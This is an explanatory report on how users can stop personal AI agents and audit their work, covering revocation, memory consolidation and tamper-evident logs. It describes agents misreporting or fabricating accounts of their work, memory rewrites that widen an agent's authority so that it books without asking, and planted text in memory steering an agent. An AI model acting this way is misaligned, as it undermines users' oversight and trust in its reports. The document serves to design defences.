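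He should pause the agent first, because that takes a few seconds, and then cancel the invitation and the restaurant helper's permission. He can leave the shop until after nine.

### How to establish that nothing more will happen

The man may still wonder whether he has missed something. Zhu and Wang propose a way to find out, which they call root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original permission that gave the agent and its helpers their authority. It is quiescent when it can no longer cause any new action at the services the system covers, and the system has accounted for every relevant action those services had already accepted.

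1. A central ledger retires the permission in a single step, called the cut. Nobody can issue new authority under it from then on. The same step fixes the list of services the work could have reached, and the list of messages between them that the system has to trace.
2. Each service on the list puts up a fence, after which it rejects any request that relies on the retired permission.
3. Each service then examines the work it holds. It reports every item as closed, accepted before the fence, moved to another valid permission, or unknown.
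4. The system matches up messages between services. Every message sent must have exactly one recorded outcome: a service accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired.
5. A separate verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that everything checks out. "Not quiescent" means that the verifier has found something still live, and "indeterminate" means that evidence is missing or contradictory.

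The fourth step is necessary because two services can each appear to have finished while a message is still on its way between them. The first might report that it has nothing to send just before it sends a message, and the second might report an empty queue just before that message arrives.

A timeout alone can never change the verdict to "quiescent". If a shop doesn't respond, the result stays indeterminate however long the user waits.

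The cut and the fences don't happen at the same moment, so a service can accept an action between them. Suppose the ledger retires the permission at 8:50:00, the restaurant accepts a booking at 8:50:03 and its fence goes up at 8:50:05. The system can still reach a verdict of "quiescent" if the restaurant supplies a signed record that it accepted the booking before the fence. The man would then have proof that nothing more can happen, but he would still have a table booked for 40 people.

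The guarantee doesn't undo anything or cover information that an agent or shop has already seen. It also doesn't mean that every program has stopped, since some may be working under other people's permissions.

Zhu and Wang prove their guarantees assuming that the list of services is complete, each service enforces its fence correctly, nobody can forge a signature, and the records survive crashes. The agent doesn't have to cooperate. The guarantees still hold if it creates long chains of helpers, delays messages or tries to pass off its work as somebody else's.

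For a personal agent, the assumption about fences is the hardest to meet. A company could build fences into its own systems, but an ordinary shop has no reason to build one for a stranger's agent. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that a service that offers no reliable status check, fence, expiry or final receipt can't contribute to a positive verdict. The man would therefore probably get "indeterminate" because of the decorations shop alone. That result is more accurate than "Agent stopped", but he would still have to phone the shop.

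The tests covered actions that an agent had scheduled before the user tried to stop it. The scheduled action still took effect in two runs with only a cancellation and in one with a cut but no fences. In two runs with both a cut and fences, the software rejected the same kind of action. One of those two runs involved a restart, and the other involved an out-of-date process.

All 17 outcomes in the test suite matched the expected ones. A separately written checker accepted the records of all 17 and rejected 44 falsified records. No outside provider took part, so these results support the method's logic but don't show whether real mail providers and shops could run it.

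### A helper that two people use

If a man stopped his agent by cutting off everything it had ever used, he would also cut off a calendar helper that reminds his sister of her own appointments. But if he left the helper running, it might go on using his authority after he had withdrawn it.

VERA, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, treats permissions as links in a graph and lets a user remove one link at a time. A shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent path of authorisation remains. Suppose a calendar helper has one path from a man, through his agent, and another directly from his sister. If he removes his link, the helper keeps the access she gave it. If her permission had come from him, her path would depend on his link, and removing it would end the helper's access.

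Zhu and Wang adopt the same principle and add a record of which permission each piece of work relies on. Let Σ be the collection of smallest sets of permissions that are each enough to authorise the work. After a user withdraws permission a, the work may continue only under a set W such that

W ∈ Σ and a ∉ W,

and every permission in W must still be valid. Reading the family calendar needs his permission or hers, so Σ = {{his}, {hers}} and the helper can continue under hers. If the two of them had a joint savings account that required both to agree, Σ would be {{his, hers}}. Withdrawing his permission would stop any transfer, because the only set contains it.

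The software has to switch to her permission explicitly, by checking again that her permission covers exactly the same operation and then recording the change. If she only let the helper read the calendar, it can't add the party. If she let it add events, the software could still allow the entry even though neither of them wants it any more, so he has to cancel the entry as well as withdraw his permission.

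VERA's rule determines who keeps access after a withdrawal. It doesn't cover work already under way, like the 9:00 invitation, so Zhu and Wang add the fences and message matching.

### What the controls do in Muse and dots

Neither product offers a certificate of this kind, according to the companies' published descriptions. The table sets out the controls they do describe.

| Control | Muse | Dots |
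|---|---|---|
| Pause | Meta's launch announcement gives no details | The user can pause a dot at any time from its profile menu |
| Disconnect an app | The user can do this at any time | Stops future access through that account; other accounts can stay connected |
| Sign out of a website | Meta's launch announcement gives no details | The user clears the site's cookies in the cloud browser settings |
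| Delete the agent | Meta's launch announcement gives no details | In the same menu as Pause |
| Scheduled work | The user can see what Muse plans to do | ChatGPT's scheduled tasks have their own pause and delete controls |

Meta doesn't explain in the announcement whether scheduled work continues after a user disconnects a service. Muse needs a stored credential to use a connected account, so a planned action on that account should fail once the credential is gone. This is an inference from the design, and it is too uncertain to rely on for anything important without checking the list of planned actions.

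OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users can pause a dot at any time. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes a separate page that lists all scheduled tasks in ChatGPT. The trade publication CMOtech reports that deleting a chat pauses the attached task rather than deleting it. It isn't clear whether pausing or deleting a dot also stops the tasks on that page, so a user who wants everything to stop should check there too.

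ChatGPT users can create a task that runs whenever a new Gmail message arrives. OpenAI delivers these events only while the connected account is authorised to access them, so disconnecting Gmail should keep that task from starting. A task that searches the web every morning would continue because it doesn't need Gmail.

OpenAI says that disconnecting an app from ChatGPT also leaves saved files, conversations and memories in place, and that users have to delete them separately. An agent could keep working from a saved copy of a letter after losing access to the mailbox it came from.

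A user can end a website session that a dot has already opened by clearing the site's cookies, according to Xcelcor, which checked the menus against OpenAI's help pages but didn't try them on an account. Disconnecting 1Password probably doesn't end the session.

A user can also revoke the agent's access in the settings of the service it is connected to. For Todoist, a to-do list service, removing the plugin in ChatGPT and revoking ChatGPT's access in Todoist are separate steps. Revoking access through the service is safer in an emergency because it works even if the agent's app has frozen.

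All these descriptions of Muse and dots come from documentation or reporting, not from tests of the controls. A user can run a harmless test by asking the agent to email them in ten minutes and then pausing the agent. If the email still arrives, pausing doesn't stop scheduled work. They can repeat the test by disconnecting the mailbox instead of pausing the agent.

### Leaving time to stop

An agent is easier to stop if its actions take a while to become final. Gmail lets people take back an email for up to 30 seconds after they press send. That is long enough to catch a typo, but too short to help if an agent sends an email while its user is asleep.

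The delay before an agent acts should last as long as the user needs to notice a mistake. Suppose an agent writes 40 routine email replies a night and gets 2% of them wrong, or 0.8 a night on average. If it holds them until 8:30 am and the user catches half of the wrong ones before then, the delay stops nearly three bad emails a week. Few people will mind getting a routine reply at 8:30 instead of 3 am. The user must already have given the agent permission to send these emails.

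Whether disconnecting the mailbox stops delayed emails also depends on where they are held. If the agent's software holds them and needs the user's token to send them, disconnecting the mailbox blocks them all. If the mail provider holds them, as with the party invitation, they go out unless the user cancels them in the mailbox. A developer who adds a delay should therefore keep the emails on the agent's side and make the pause button apply to them.

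Drafts are safer still for messages that commit the user to something, but an agent that only writes drafts can't finish much overnight.

For deletions, the bin provides the delay, but only if the agent can't empty it. One Gmail permission lets software move messages to the bin but not delete them permanently. Gmail itself still erases binned messages after a set time. If an agent wrongly bins every receipt as it arrives from January onwards and the user notices in April, the receipts from the first two months will already be gone.

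A backup can last longer if the agent has no access to it. A synchronised folder isn't a backup by itself, because it copies deletions between devices too. Restoring a backup can also remove good work. If the last backup ran at midnight and the agent damaged a folder at 3 am, restoring the whole folder at 8 am would discard everything the agent had done correctly there since midnight. Restoring only the damaged files avoids this, but the user has to know which ones they are.

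## What does overnight memory consolidation change?

The agent may also have rewritten its own notes overnight, and restoring a damaged folder does not undo those changes. This memory consolidation changes what every later session starts with, whereas context compaction affects only one session. It can change how the agent uses its permissions even when the permissions themselves stay the same.

### What happens at 3 am

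OpenClaw calls this process dreaming. An earlier version of OpenClaw's documentation described it as switched off unless the user chose it. It is now on by default and runs at 3 am. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* sets out what happens:

1. The software gathers recent material: daily notes, records of what the agent looked up in its memory, and transcripts of conversations. It leaves out transcripts of scheduled jobs and helper agents.
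2. It picks out individual statements as candidates for long-term memory and removes duplicates.
3. It looks for recurring themes, which slightly raise the scores of related candidates.
4. It scores each candidate and drops those that miss any of three fixed thresholds.
5. A model with no access to tools compares the remaining candidates with MEMORY.md, the long-term memory file. It decides which to add, which to merge with an existing entry and which should replace an older one.
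6. Ordinary software checks the result, saves the previous version of the file and writes the new one, which later sessions load.

In step 5 the model returns only decisions, and the software builds each new entry from the original note, so the model has little chance to reword anything. But the software keeps at most about 160 tokens (roughly 120 English words) of each recalled snippet, so a long note could lose a condition that comes at the end.

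Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a similar process, offered as a research preview to developers who build agents on its platform. Claude reads an existing memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store in which it merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds new insights.

OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) explains that ChatGPT also has a background process that draws on many conversations and revises facts as time passes. For example, a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. Dots may work differently.

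| | OpenClaw | Anthropic's Dreams | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it runs | 3 am by default | When a developer starts it | In the background |
| Main material | Daily notes, memory lookups, conversations | A memory store and 1–100 past sessions | Past conversations |
| Earlier version | Saved before each rewrite | Left untouched | OpenAI's announcement gives no details |
| What a person can review | Counts and short highlights of the changes | The whole new store | A summary, which may omit details |

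OpenClaw's design draws on *Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a model needs less computation to answer a question if it has studied the material beforehand. The researchers split maths problems into background and a question, and let the model work on the background first. The model then needed only about a fifth of the computation at question time to reach the same accuracy. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on one set of problems and 18% on a harder set, and it helped most when the question was easy to predict. These results support using idle time to prepare, but they provide little evidence about whether a model preserves a user's rules, because the background to a maths problem contains no rules that anyone could break later.

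### "She approved the hotel on Tuesday"

Suppose a woman lets her agent spend up to $400 on a hotel booking and leaves it to judge when to ask her first. On Tuesday it asks about a hotel in Lisbon and she approves it. Over the next two weeks she approves two more. An agent that rewrites its notes freely might end up with this:

| When | Stored note | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday evening | She approved the Lisbon hotel: two nights, $360, free cancellation | Nothing yet |
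| Tuesday night | She approved the hotel on Tuesday | The city, the price and the free cancellation |
| Two weeks later | She approves hotels | The dates, and the fact that the agent asked each time |
| A month later | Hotel bookings don't need her approval | The fact that she never said so |

"She approves hotels" could mean that she usually says yes to them, or that hotels need her approval, in which case the agent should keep asking. The final rewrite keeps only the wrong meaning.

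In December the agent finds a non-refundable room for $390, for a trip she is still only considering, and books it without asking. Her permission hasn't changed since November, but the agent's estimate of the chance that she would object has. Suppose she catches half of the mistakes she is asked about. If the agent had put the chance at 10%, asking would have been worth 0.1 × 0.5 × $390 = $19.50. With the new note, it might put the chance at 0.1%, which makes asking worth about 20 cents. That is less than the 50 cents an interruption costs her, so the agent doesn't ask.

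Three approvals are very weak evidence for such a low estimate. She may even have picked two of the hotels herself.

The note would do much less damage if separate software required approval for every booking, because the agent could then only propose the room. Muse's rule that the user must approve a purchase total works this way. An action reviewer that counts only the user's own messages as consent would also ignore the note. One that reads the agent's memory might accept the note as proof that she had agreed.

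*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, describes the general problem. A stored preference can silently fill in the details of an action, and a method that worked once can become a routine the agent repeats where it no longer fits. The survey names five properties that a system should preserve as it processes its records. Two would rule out the hotel rewrite. "Authority monotonicity" means, roughly, that processing a record shouldn't give it more power to justify actions than it had. "Scope non-expansion" means that a note about one booking shouldn't come to cover all bookings. The other three concern tracking where a record came from, carrying deletions through to everything derived from it, and being able to trace what a rollback would have to undo.

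### Lost rules, invented preferences and planted text

Consolidation can remove a rule that the user still wants. Suppose the woman tells her agent in March never to email her former landlord, because a lawyer is handling their dispute. Whether OpenClaw moved that sentence into long-term memory would depend partly on this score:

score = 0.30 × relevance + 0.24 × frequency + 0.15 × variety of queries + 0.15 × recency + 0.10 × recurrence over several days + 0.06 × richness of concepts.

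Frequency, variety of queries and recurrence together make up 0.49 of the score, so nearly half of it rewards things that come up repeatedly, such as the user's coffee order. A rule the user states once that matters twice a year would score low, and might also fail the separate threshold for how often the agent has recalled it. The scoring is therefore sensible for preferences but poor for prohibitions, which are often most valuable when they almost never come up.

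Rules already in the file have some protection. OpenClaw rejects a rewrite that removes more than 25% of the earlier entries. That still lets ten out of 40 go in one night, and if nothing new came in, five nights at the limit would leave 11. If each night's rewrite had even a 0.1% chance of dropping the rule about the landlord, the chance of losing it within a year would be

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 31%.

The reverse also happens, when a rule outlives its purpose. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling a tool that collects research for him to bring only peer-reviewed work. Much of the best material in his field then began to appear as preprints and white papers, but for months the tool left it out because the old rule was still in his memory file. He got no error message, and noticed because colleagues kept emailing him papers that the tool should have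 found.

An agent invents a preference when it draws a bad inference from true facts. If the woman orders vegetarian food for three dinners because a friend is visiting, her agent may record that she is vegetarian. She will probably notice the next time it suggests a restaurant. She would take longer to notice if the agent inferred from two urgent invoices that she likes to pay invoices immediately.

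Ding and colleagues warn that text planted by someone else can stay in an agent's memory and take effect long after the attacker's session has ended, so checking the current message for hostile text won't find it. In *Agents of Chaos*, a study of OpenClaw agents with real accounts, one agent saved a link to a document that an outsider could edit. The outsider later changed the document, and the agent began removing people from a chat server. A source and date on that memory would have been accurate but wouldn't have helped, because the link stayed the same while the document changed.

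OpenClaw removes candidate memories marked as untrusted before the model sees them. This is stronger than lowering their score, because repetition can't get them through, but it depends on correct labels. If an agent restates a request from a stranger's email and the software labels the result as the agent's own note, the request could pass. Text that an agent writes directly into the memory file during the day skips the nightly checks.

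The three failures need different safeguards:

| Change | What the user may notice | Does a source on each memory help? | Does a list of changes help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A restriction disappears | Nothing, until the agent breaks it | No, because there is no entry left to check | Yes, if it includes deletions |
| The agent invents a preference | Odd choices | Yes, if she can open the original notes | Yes |
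| An outsider's text survives | Nothing, until it takes effect | Yes, if the label is correct | Only if she realises the text isn't hers |

### What the studies measure

Most research on agents' memory tries to make it work better. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works and found that they focus more on storing and retrieving information than on governing it, recovering from errors or giving it up. They say the collection does not cover the whole field. They call rollback, which is a return to an earlier state, "the rarest capability".

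OpenAI's results for ChatGPT are the nearest thing to a measurement of whether consolidated memory preserves instructions. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the figures:

| Test | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

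The middle row matters most for oversight because OpenAI counts instructions such as "don't bring up Stan again" as preferences. The improvement is large, but the newer system still failed about 29% of the time on this test. The figures compare two complete memory systems that both used some form of dreaming, so they don't isolate the effect of dreaming. They also come from a chatbot's answers, and an agent's mistakes can do more harm. An email to the landlord could harm the woman's case, which is more serious than suggesting a meat recipe to a vegetarian.

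Some evidence suggests that memory can make an agent less safe without any retraining. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) found that a coding agent refused harmful requests less often once it could draw on a memory of its earlier work. The experiment didn't test overnight consolidation.

A more direct test would give two copies of an agent the same 100 restrictions, consolidate one copy's notes for 90 nights, leave the other's unchanged, and count how many restrictions each still followed. Downes (2026), in *Memory should be sovereign, and measurable*, reports that Mozilla has proposed an Agent Memory System Card, a template for documenting memory systems so that people can compare them. The card would be a good place for developers to publish the share of restrictions their agents still followed after the 90 nights.

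### Keeping permissions out of memory

The best protection is to store permissions where consolidation can't write. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) proposes letting experience change what an adaptive agent attempts, while a check outside the adaptive part decides which attempts go ahead. He hasn't tested this part of the design, since his experiments used a simulated single-celled organism, but the reasoning applies to any agent that edits its own notes. If the woman's mail software blocks messages to her landlord's address, the agent's email will fail even if consolidation has deleted every note about the dispute.

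This works only for rules that software can check. A rule such as "Be tactful with my sister" has to stay in memory, where a model may reword it. Anthropic lets developers tell a dream which content to preserve unchanged, which should help with such rules, though it still relies on a model following an instruction. Anthropic also says that commands to change a particular line generally have no effect, so a developer who finds a wrong memory has to edit it directly.

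Every memory should also carry its source and date. OpenClaw requires each promoted entry to name the file and lines it came from. The simulated characters in *Generative Agents* (Park and colleagues, 2023) likewise stored each conclusion with pointers to the observations behind it. With such pointers, the woman could open "She approves hotels" and see that it came from three approvals, each for a particular hotel. ChatGPT can list sources below an answer, including past chats, saved memories and connected emails. This helps her trace a strange suggestion, but only after the memory has affected an answer.

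A list of overnight changes lets a user catch mistakes earlier. OpenClaw records in a file called DREAMS.md how many entries it added, merged and replaced, along with short highlights. But ten changes a night would come to 3,650 a year, and few people would read them all. A better report would show only deleted restrictions and new notes about spending, sending, deleting or sharing, and leave out minor preferences such as a coffee order.

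If she finds a mistake, she needs the earlier version. Anthropic's arrangement is safer here because the new store has no effect until a developer attaches it to a session. OpenClaw saves the old file but starts using the new one immediately. Restoring an old version of the notes discards good entries made since then and may bring back something the user had asked the agent to forget.

Some memories should take effect only after she approves them. If a new note would make the agent ask less often about money, the software could hold it and ask her, "You approved three hotels this month. Should I keep asking, or book refundable rooms up to $200 a night?" If she chooses the second option, the software should create a real permission with a price limit and an end date. The memory then only needs to record which hotels she likes.

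Consolidation can also expose credentials. OpenClaw doesn't redact secrets from transcripts before dreaming reads them, so a password the user types into a chat could end up in a file that later sessions load, even if the agent has a credential broker. Users should never give an agent a password in conversation.

### What "forget" deletes

Suppose a man tells his agent that he has chemotherapy on Thursdays. Over the next few nights, the agent derives two notes from this: keep Thursdays free, and avoid crowded restaurants. Later he asks it to forget the chemotherapy. If it deletes only the original statement, the other notes will still affect his calendar, and someone who saw them could guess that he is ill. But deleting them automatically may be wrong, because he might still want his Thursdays free. The agent should show him the derived notes and let him choose which to delete.

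Meta says users can tell Muse to forget specific things it has learned. The launch announcement gives no details about summaries Muse has already built from those things. The copy of Muse's files that James obtained contained both activity logs and memory files, so a fact can exist in more than one place on the same machine.

ChatGPT has several memory controls that sound alike. According to OpenAI's help page on memory, "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to something but leaves the original source in place. "Delete and turn off memory" removes the remembered information shown in the summary and turns memory off, but keeps past chats. The summary may omit information that memory can draw on, so an item missing from it may still be remembered. These controls may not cover everything a dot keeps, because a dot also has its own cloud computer, where a saved file could contain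 the same fact.

OpenClaw's forget command makes future scans skip the conversations the user selects. OpenClaw also rereads the daily notes just before writing to long-term memory and leaves out anything the user has deleted from them. Deleting a note on the day it was made is therefore more effective than deleting it a week later, when MEMORY.md may already contain an entry based on it.

Ding and colleagues describe deletion in such systems as "a retrieval edit, not an erasure", meaning that the software stops returning a record that still exists. Asking the agent whether it remembers something is therefore a poor test. A user could instead tell it a harmless invented preference, such as never staying above the third floor, and ask it the next day to forget this. After another night, they could request hotel suggestions in a new session. If the agent still favours low floors, something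 derived from the preference has survived.

### Fewer questions

Turning memory off would avoid these problems, but the agent would then have to ask for the same details before every trip. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT's memory already includes the preferences of a traveller to Singapore, who wants strong air conditioning and a quiet dinner. If an agent plans three trips a month and memory saves three questions per trip, the user gets 108 fewer questions a year and can give more attention to questions about money.

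Tidying also makes memory more useful. Illingworth cites an Anthropic report in which two models played the video game Pokémon Red. One kept 413 memory files and won one badge, while the other kept nine files and won four badges. The gap may be due to differences between the models rather than their notes. Still, an agent with hundreds of overlapping files could easily miss the one it needs.

The woman can have most of this benefit at little risk if her agent uses memory to choose what to propose and her permissions to decide whether it may act. For the December trip, it would remember that she likes free cancellation, find a refundable room instead of the $390 one, and ask her about it. She could then tell it that she hasn't decided whether to go.

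## What record lets a user check the work afterwards?

A list of overnight memory changes shows a user how her agent may act differently in future. She needs an audit trail to check what it has already done. Most software keeps a log, but an ordinary log often doesn't connect an action with the permission that allowed it or with its effect.

Suppose a piano teacher lets her agent answer routine emails about lesson times while she sleeps. It sends an email at 2:14 a.m., and an ordinary log records the time, the command and the word "success". The log entry would look the same whether the agent had confirmed a lesson, promised a refund, or followed a stranger's hidden instructions and sent him the teacher's list of pupils. Anthropic described this problem with misled agents, whose logs contain "no after-the-fact signal to find".

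### One complete entry

In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov proposes a record that follows a chain of responsibility. It would link the user's delegation, the agent's identity and its authority at that moment, the action the agent chose, the model or tool it used, and the resulting change in the outside world. He argues that having the user's credential doesn't show that she authorised a particular action. If the teacher, her agent and a thief all use the same login, the mail provider's log may look the same in all three cases.

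An entry should also show what started the work, what the agent had read and whether anyone approved the action. Here is an invented entry for the 2:14 email.

| Part | Entry | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Email from a pupil's father, received at 2:11 am | Mail provider |
| Permission | Number 7, third version: reply to current families about lesson times, up to ten emails a night, until 31 December | Software that stores permissions |
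| Agent and model | Her agent, with the exact model version; no helpers | Agent's software |
| Information loaded | The father's email; Thursday's calendar; a note that she doesn't teach after 6 pm | Agent's software |
| Action | Email to the father: "Thursday at 4 pm is fine" | Action reviewer |
| Review | Allowed at 2:13 under permission 7 | Action reviewer |
| User's approval | None; permission 7 doesn't require it | Action reviewer |
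| Credential | Mail token B | Credential broker |
| External effect | Accepted for delivery at 2:14, with the provider's message number | Mail provider |
| Agent's explanation | "Thursday at 4 was free" | The agent |

The parts of the record need a shared identifier so that software can join them. For example, ai-tool-guard checks agents' actions and records each decision with its own identifier, a time and a verdict of allow, deny or require approval, according to its documentation, *Complete Audit Trail*. Developers can use the identifier to find matching entries in other logs.

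The credential row contains only a label, because a token would let anyone who could read the log use the teacher's mailbox. Recording the model version lets a developer who discovers a fault in one version find every action that version took. The entry should also give the version of any outside tool, if it has one, since Anthropic points out that a remote tool can change its behaviour after a user approves it.

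Software can record what it loaded into the model's working text, but not which parts influenced the model. If the agent had leaked the list of pupils, the "information loaded" row might include a stranger's email that arrived just before. An investigator could start with that email, though its presence in the record wouldn't prove that it caused the leak.

Shkolnikov says a record like this need not expose the model's private reasoning. That makes it practical for products such as dots, which hide their reasoning from users, according to *OpenAI Dots Might Be the Biggest Deal for AI Beginners Since ChatGPT* (Karo, 2026). Shkolnikov proposes the chain as part of a larger design and hasn't tested it.

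### When the agent's account is wrong

The agent's own explanation is the least reliable record. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists several weaknesses of agents built on language models, including a tendency to make up answers, lose track of a task over a long session and misstate how confident they are. All three can affect a report the agent writes after working all night.

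An agent can also make up an explanation of its own behaviour. In September 2026 Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, wrote that Muse had read his private messages without permission, which Meta disputed. Muse had explained that it saw them in his notifications. Reece (2026) writes in *Muse privacy and trust* that Muse clearly hallucinated that explanation.

Reece, who develops Mac software, tried to reproduce the access with his own app. The Mac blocked it from reading the message database directly. When he tried to go through another program that had access, the Mac showed a permission request that Aten would have noticed. Reece concludes that Muse probably didn't read the database without permission, but says it is "really hard to go back in time" and establish what went wrong. His two tests also don't rule out the method that Reuters later reproduced with Signal messages, which used screenshots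 and accessibility settings. A record made by the Mac of which program captured the screen and when could have helped settle the question.

The simplest way to check a single action is to look at the result. Columbus reports that when VentureBeat tested Muse, the agent added a row of data to a Google Sheet. Anyone could confirm this by opening the sheet. The teacher can't do that for hundreds of actions, but software can compare the agent's claims, such as a morning report that it has replied to three families, with records from elsewhere.

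| Agent's claim | Action reviewer | Credential broker | Mail provider | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Replied to the Khans" | Allowed one email | Used the token once | Accepted one email | The claim is true |
| "Replied to the Lees" | No proposal | No use of the token | No email | The agent never tried to send it |
| "Replied to the Novaks" | Allowed one email | Used the token once | Rejected the address | The agent ignored an error |
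| None | No proposal | No use of the token | Accepted one email | The teacher sent it herself, or something used another route into the account |

The claim about the Lees is false, and any one of the three other records shows this. Only the mail provider's record shows that the claim about the Novaks is false, because everything on the agent's side worked. The last row matters for security because an email that the agent's own system didn't record may mean that someone has bypassed the reviewer.

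This comparison can confirm that an action happened, but not that it was right. For example, the agent may have offered the Khans a time when the teacher is busy. Work with no outside effect is harder still to check. If the agent says it has read a 40-page exam syllabus and found no changes, software can confirm that the agent loaded all 40 pages, but not that it compared them properly with last year's.

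The records must also come from somewhere the agent can't write to. According to Sheasha, Muse's security services are out of the agent's reach and include separate models that inspect the main model's inputs and outputs. Records made there would be independent of the agent. But the archive of files that Muse gave James also contained activity logs, and it apparently came from the agent's own part of the machine. Meta's launch announcement doesn't explain which records go into the audit trail that users see.

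### Storage that reveals changes

An agent that could edit its own record could remove evidence of its mistakes, either deliberately or while tidying up files. Shkolnikov therefore lists erasing the record among the things an agent must never be able to do. Append-only storage accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. If an entry is wrong, somebody adds a correction and leaves the original in place.

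A hash chain makes tampering visible. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same one. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁).

If someone changes a log entry, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so a copy of the latest fingerprint has to be kept somewhere that person can't alter. Genie9, which sells audit software, says its product saves a copy to write-once storage every hour. Anyone who has the records can recalculate the fingerprints without access to the company's systems.

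This arrangement leaves up to an hour in which somebody could rewrite recent entries undetected. A hash chain also can't reveal entries that were false when written or actions that nobody recorded. Finding those requires the comparison with outside records.

Some products that advertise audit logs leave this protection to the customer. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance* explains that the company's agent platform produces a record of each security event but has no audit database. The operator must send the records elsewhere and decide how long to keep them and how to prevent changes. Someone running OpenClaw at home must also protect the log, because the agent can probably edit any log on the computer when the sandbox is off. Sending each entry to a second computer, through an account that can add entries but not delete them, would protect the copy.

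The teacher should be able to read the whole record. Her agent may need parts of it to answer questions about its work, but giving it everything is risky because the entries may contain hostile text from emails. An agent asked to summarise such a log could be misled by that text a second time. When Anthropic's staff discussed a harmful prompt in a chat that some agents read, they added a distinctive marker so that they would notice if an agent picked the text up.

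The agent's developer needs some information to find faults and attacks, but not necessarily the teacher's emails. OpenAI has previewed a system for business customers in which the customer receives the full safety alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer shares more. A personal agent could work the same way. The log should also record when someone reads it. *Compliance Audit Log (SEC-007)* describes a system in which each export adds an entry showing the number of rows, the format and the filters used. This doesn't prevent copying, but it lets the owner find out about it.

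### How much can a spot check find?

Nobody will read every entry. Suppose the teacher's agent takes 500 actions in a week, five of them bad, and she reviews 25 at random. The chance that her sample includes at least one bad action is

1 − (475/500 × 474/499 × 473/498 × 472/497 × 471/496) ≈ 23%.

Each fraction is the chance that one more of the five bad actions falls outside her sample. She would have to review 65 actions to have an even chance of finding at least one of the five. For a 95% chance, she would have to review 225, nearly half of the week's actions.

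A clean sample is weak evidence too. If 55 of the 500 actions were bad, she would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none of them in a sample of 25.

These figures assume that she recognises every bad action she sees. If she recognises only half, her chance of finding at least one in a sample of 25 drops from 23% to 12%. In Anthropic's approval experiment, paid testers caught a dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, and at that rate her chance would be about 3%. Reading a log is a different task, because she has more time than someone facing an approval request but doesn't have to decide on each entry. A developer could measure how well people spot errors by giving them the same night's work as a log, a summary or a replay, planting a few errors and counting how many they find in ten minutes.

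Random checks are better at finding recurring faults. If the agent makes five bad mistakes every week, four weekly reviews of 25 actions each have a 64% chance of including at least one. Finding one would let the teacher correct the cause, but most of the mistakes would still go unnoticed.

She could instead review the actions she can't undo first. Suppose 20 of the 500 are emails, payments or shared files. The table compares two ways to choose 25 actions to review, again assuming she recognises every error she sees.

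| What went wrong | 25 actions at random | All 20 irreversible actions and five others at random |
|---|---|---|
| One bad payment | 5% chance of finding it | Certain to find it |
| Five bad reversible actions | 23% chance of finding at least one | 5% chance of finding at least one |

The second method is better for most people because a bad payment usually does more harm than a misplaced file. But the method misses harm from easily undone actions that the user doesn't discover in time. For example, the agent might create a mail filter that sends fraud warnings from a user's bank to a folder she never opens. She could delete the filter in seconds, but she may not learn it exists until someone has emptied her account.

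The user should therefore also review any action that changes what she will see or what the agent will do later, such as a new filter, a forwarding address or a switched-off alert. These are usually few. She can use her remaining reviews on a random sample, which may turn up a kind of mistake that nobody thought to list.

None of these methods catches work the agent failed to do, because the log has no entry for it. The software also needs a list of jobs that should have run, so it can report the missing ones.

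### A morning summary

Most users will read a summary and open the full record only when something looks wrong. If the model writes the whole summary, it can repeat its own false claims or leave out an embarrassing error. As with an approval request, ordinary software should supply the facts, here from the independent records, and the model can add its explanations. The teacher's summary might look like this:

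- **Doesn't match:** The agent reported a reply to the Lees. Your mail provider has no such email.
- **Failed:** The mail provider rejected the address for the Novaks.
- **Didn't run:** The 4 am check of the exam board's website.
- **Can't be undone:** One email, moving the Khans' lesson to Thursday at 4 pm.
- **Changes what you will see:** One new mail filter.
- **Routine:** 61 newsletters moved to the archive. Five chosen at random are ready to check.

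The order of the summary matters because she might stop reading if it opened with cheerful news about 61 newsletters. On a quiet night the summary could be one line long, which would help her notice a longer one.

The software can also look for patterns that no single entry shows. The ai-tool-guard example includes an alert for repeated denials in one session. If the reviewer blocks five of an agent's emails, none are sent, but the agent may have misunderstood the job or come under attack.

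### What Muse, dots and Cowork show

Meta promises an audit trail for Muse. Users can also open the agent's notes and session logs in a file browser, according to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026). It isn't clear that most of them know this, and reading raw session logs would take more patience than most people have.

Dots have a list called Recent Activity. In early October, *OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026) showed a busy day's entries on this list, but Voorhees complained that he couldn't search his conversation with the dot. Each user has only one dot, so the conversation soon gets long, and he had to scroll back through it to find something from earlier the same day. Without search, even a complete record can be little help to someone who remembers roughly what happened but not when.

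For employers, the differences are larger.

| Agent | What the user can see | What an administrator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | Past and planned actions; notes and session logs | No console or audit export that Columbus could find in September |
| Dots | Recent Activity; the conversation; the dot's work | OpenAI has separate controls for company workspaces |
| Claude Cowork | Anthropic's article on containment gives no details | Event logs, collected afterwards |

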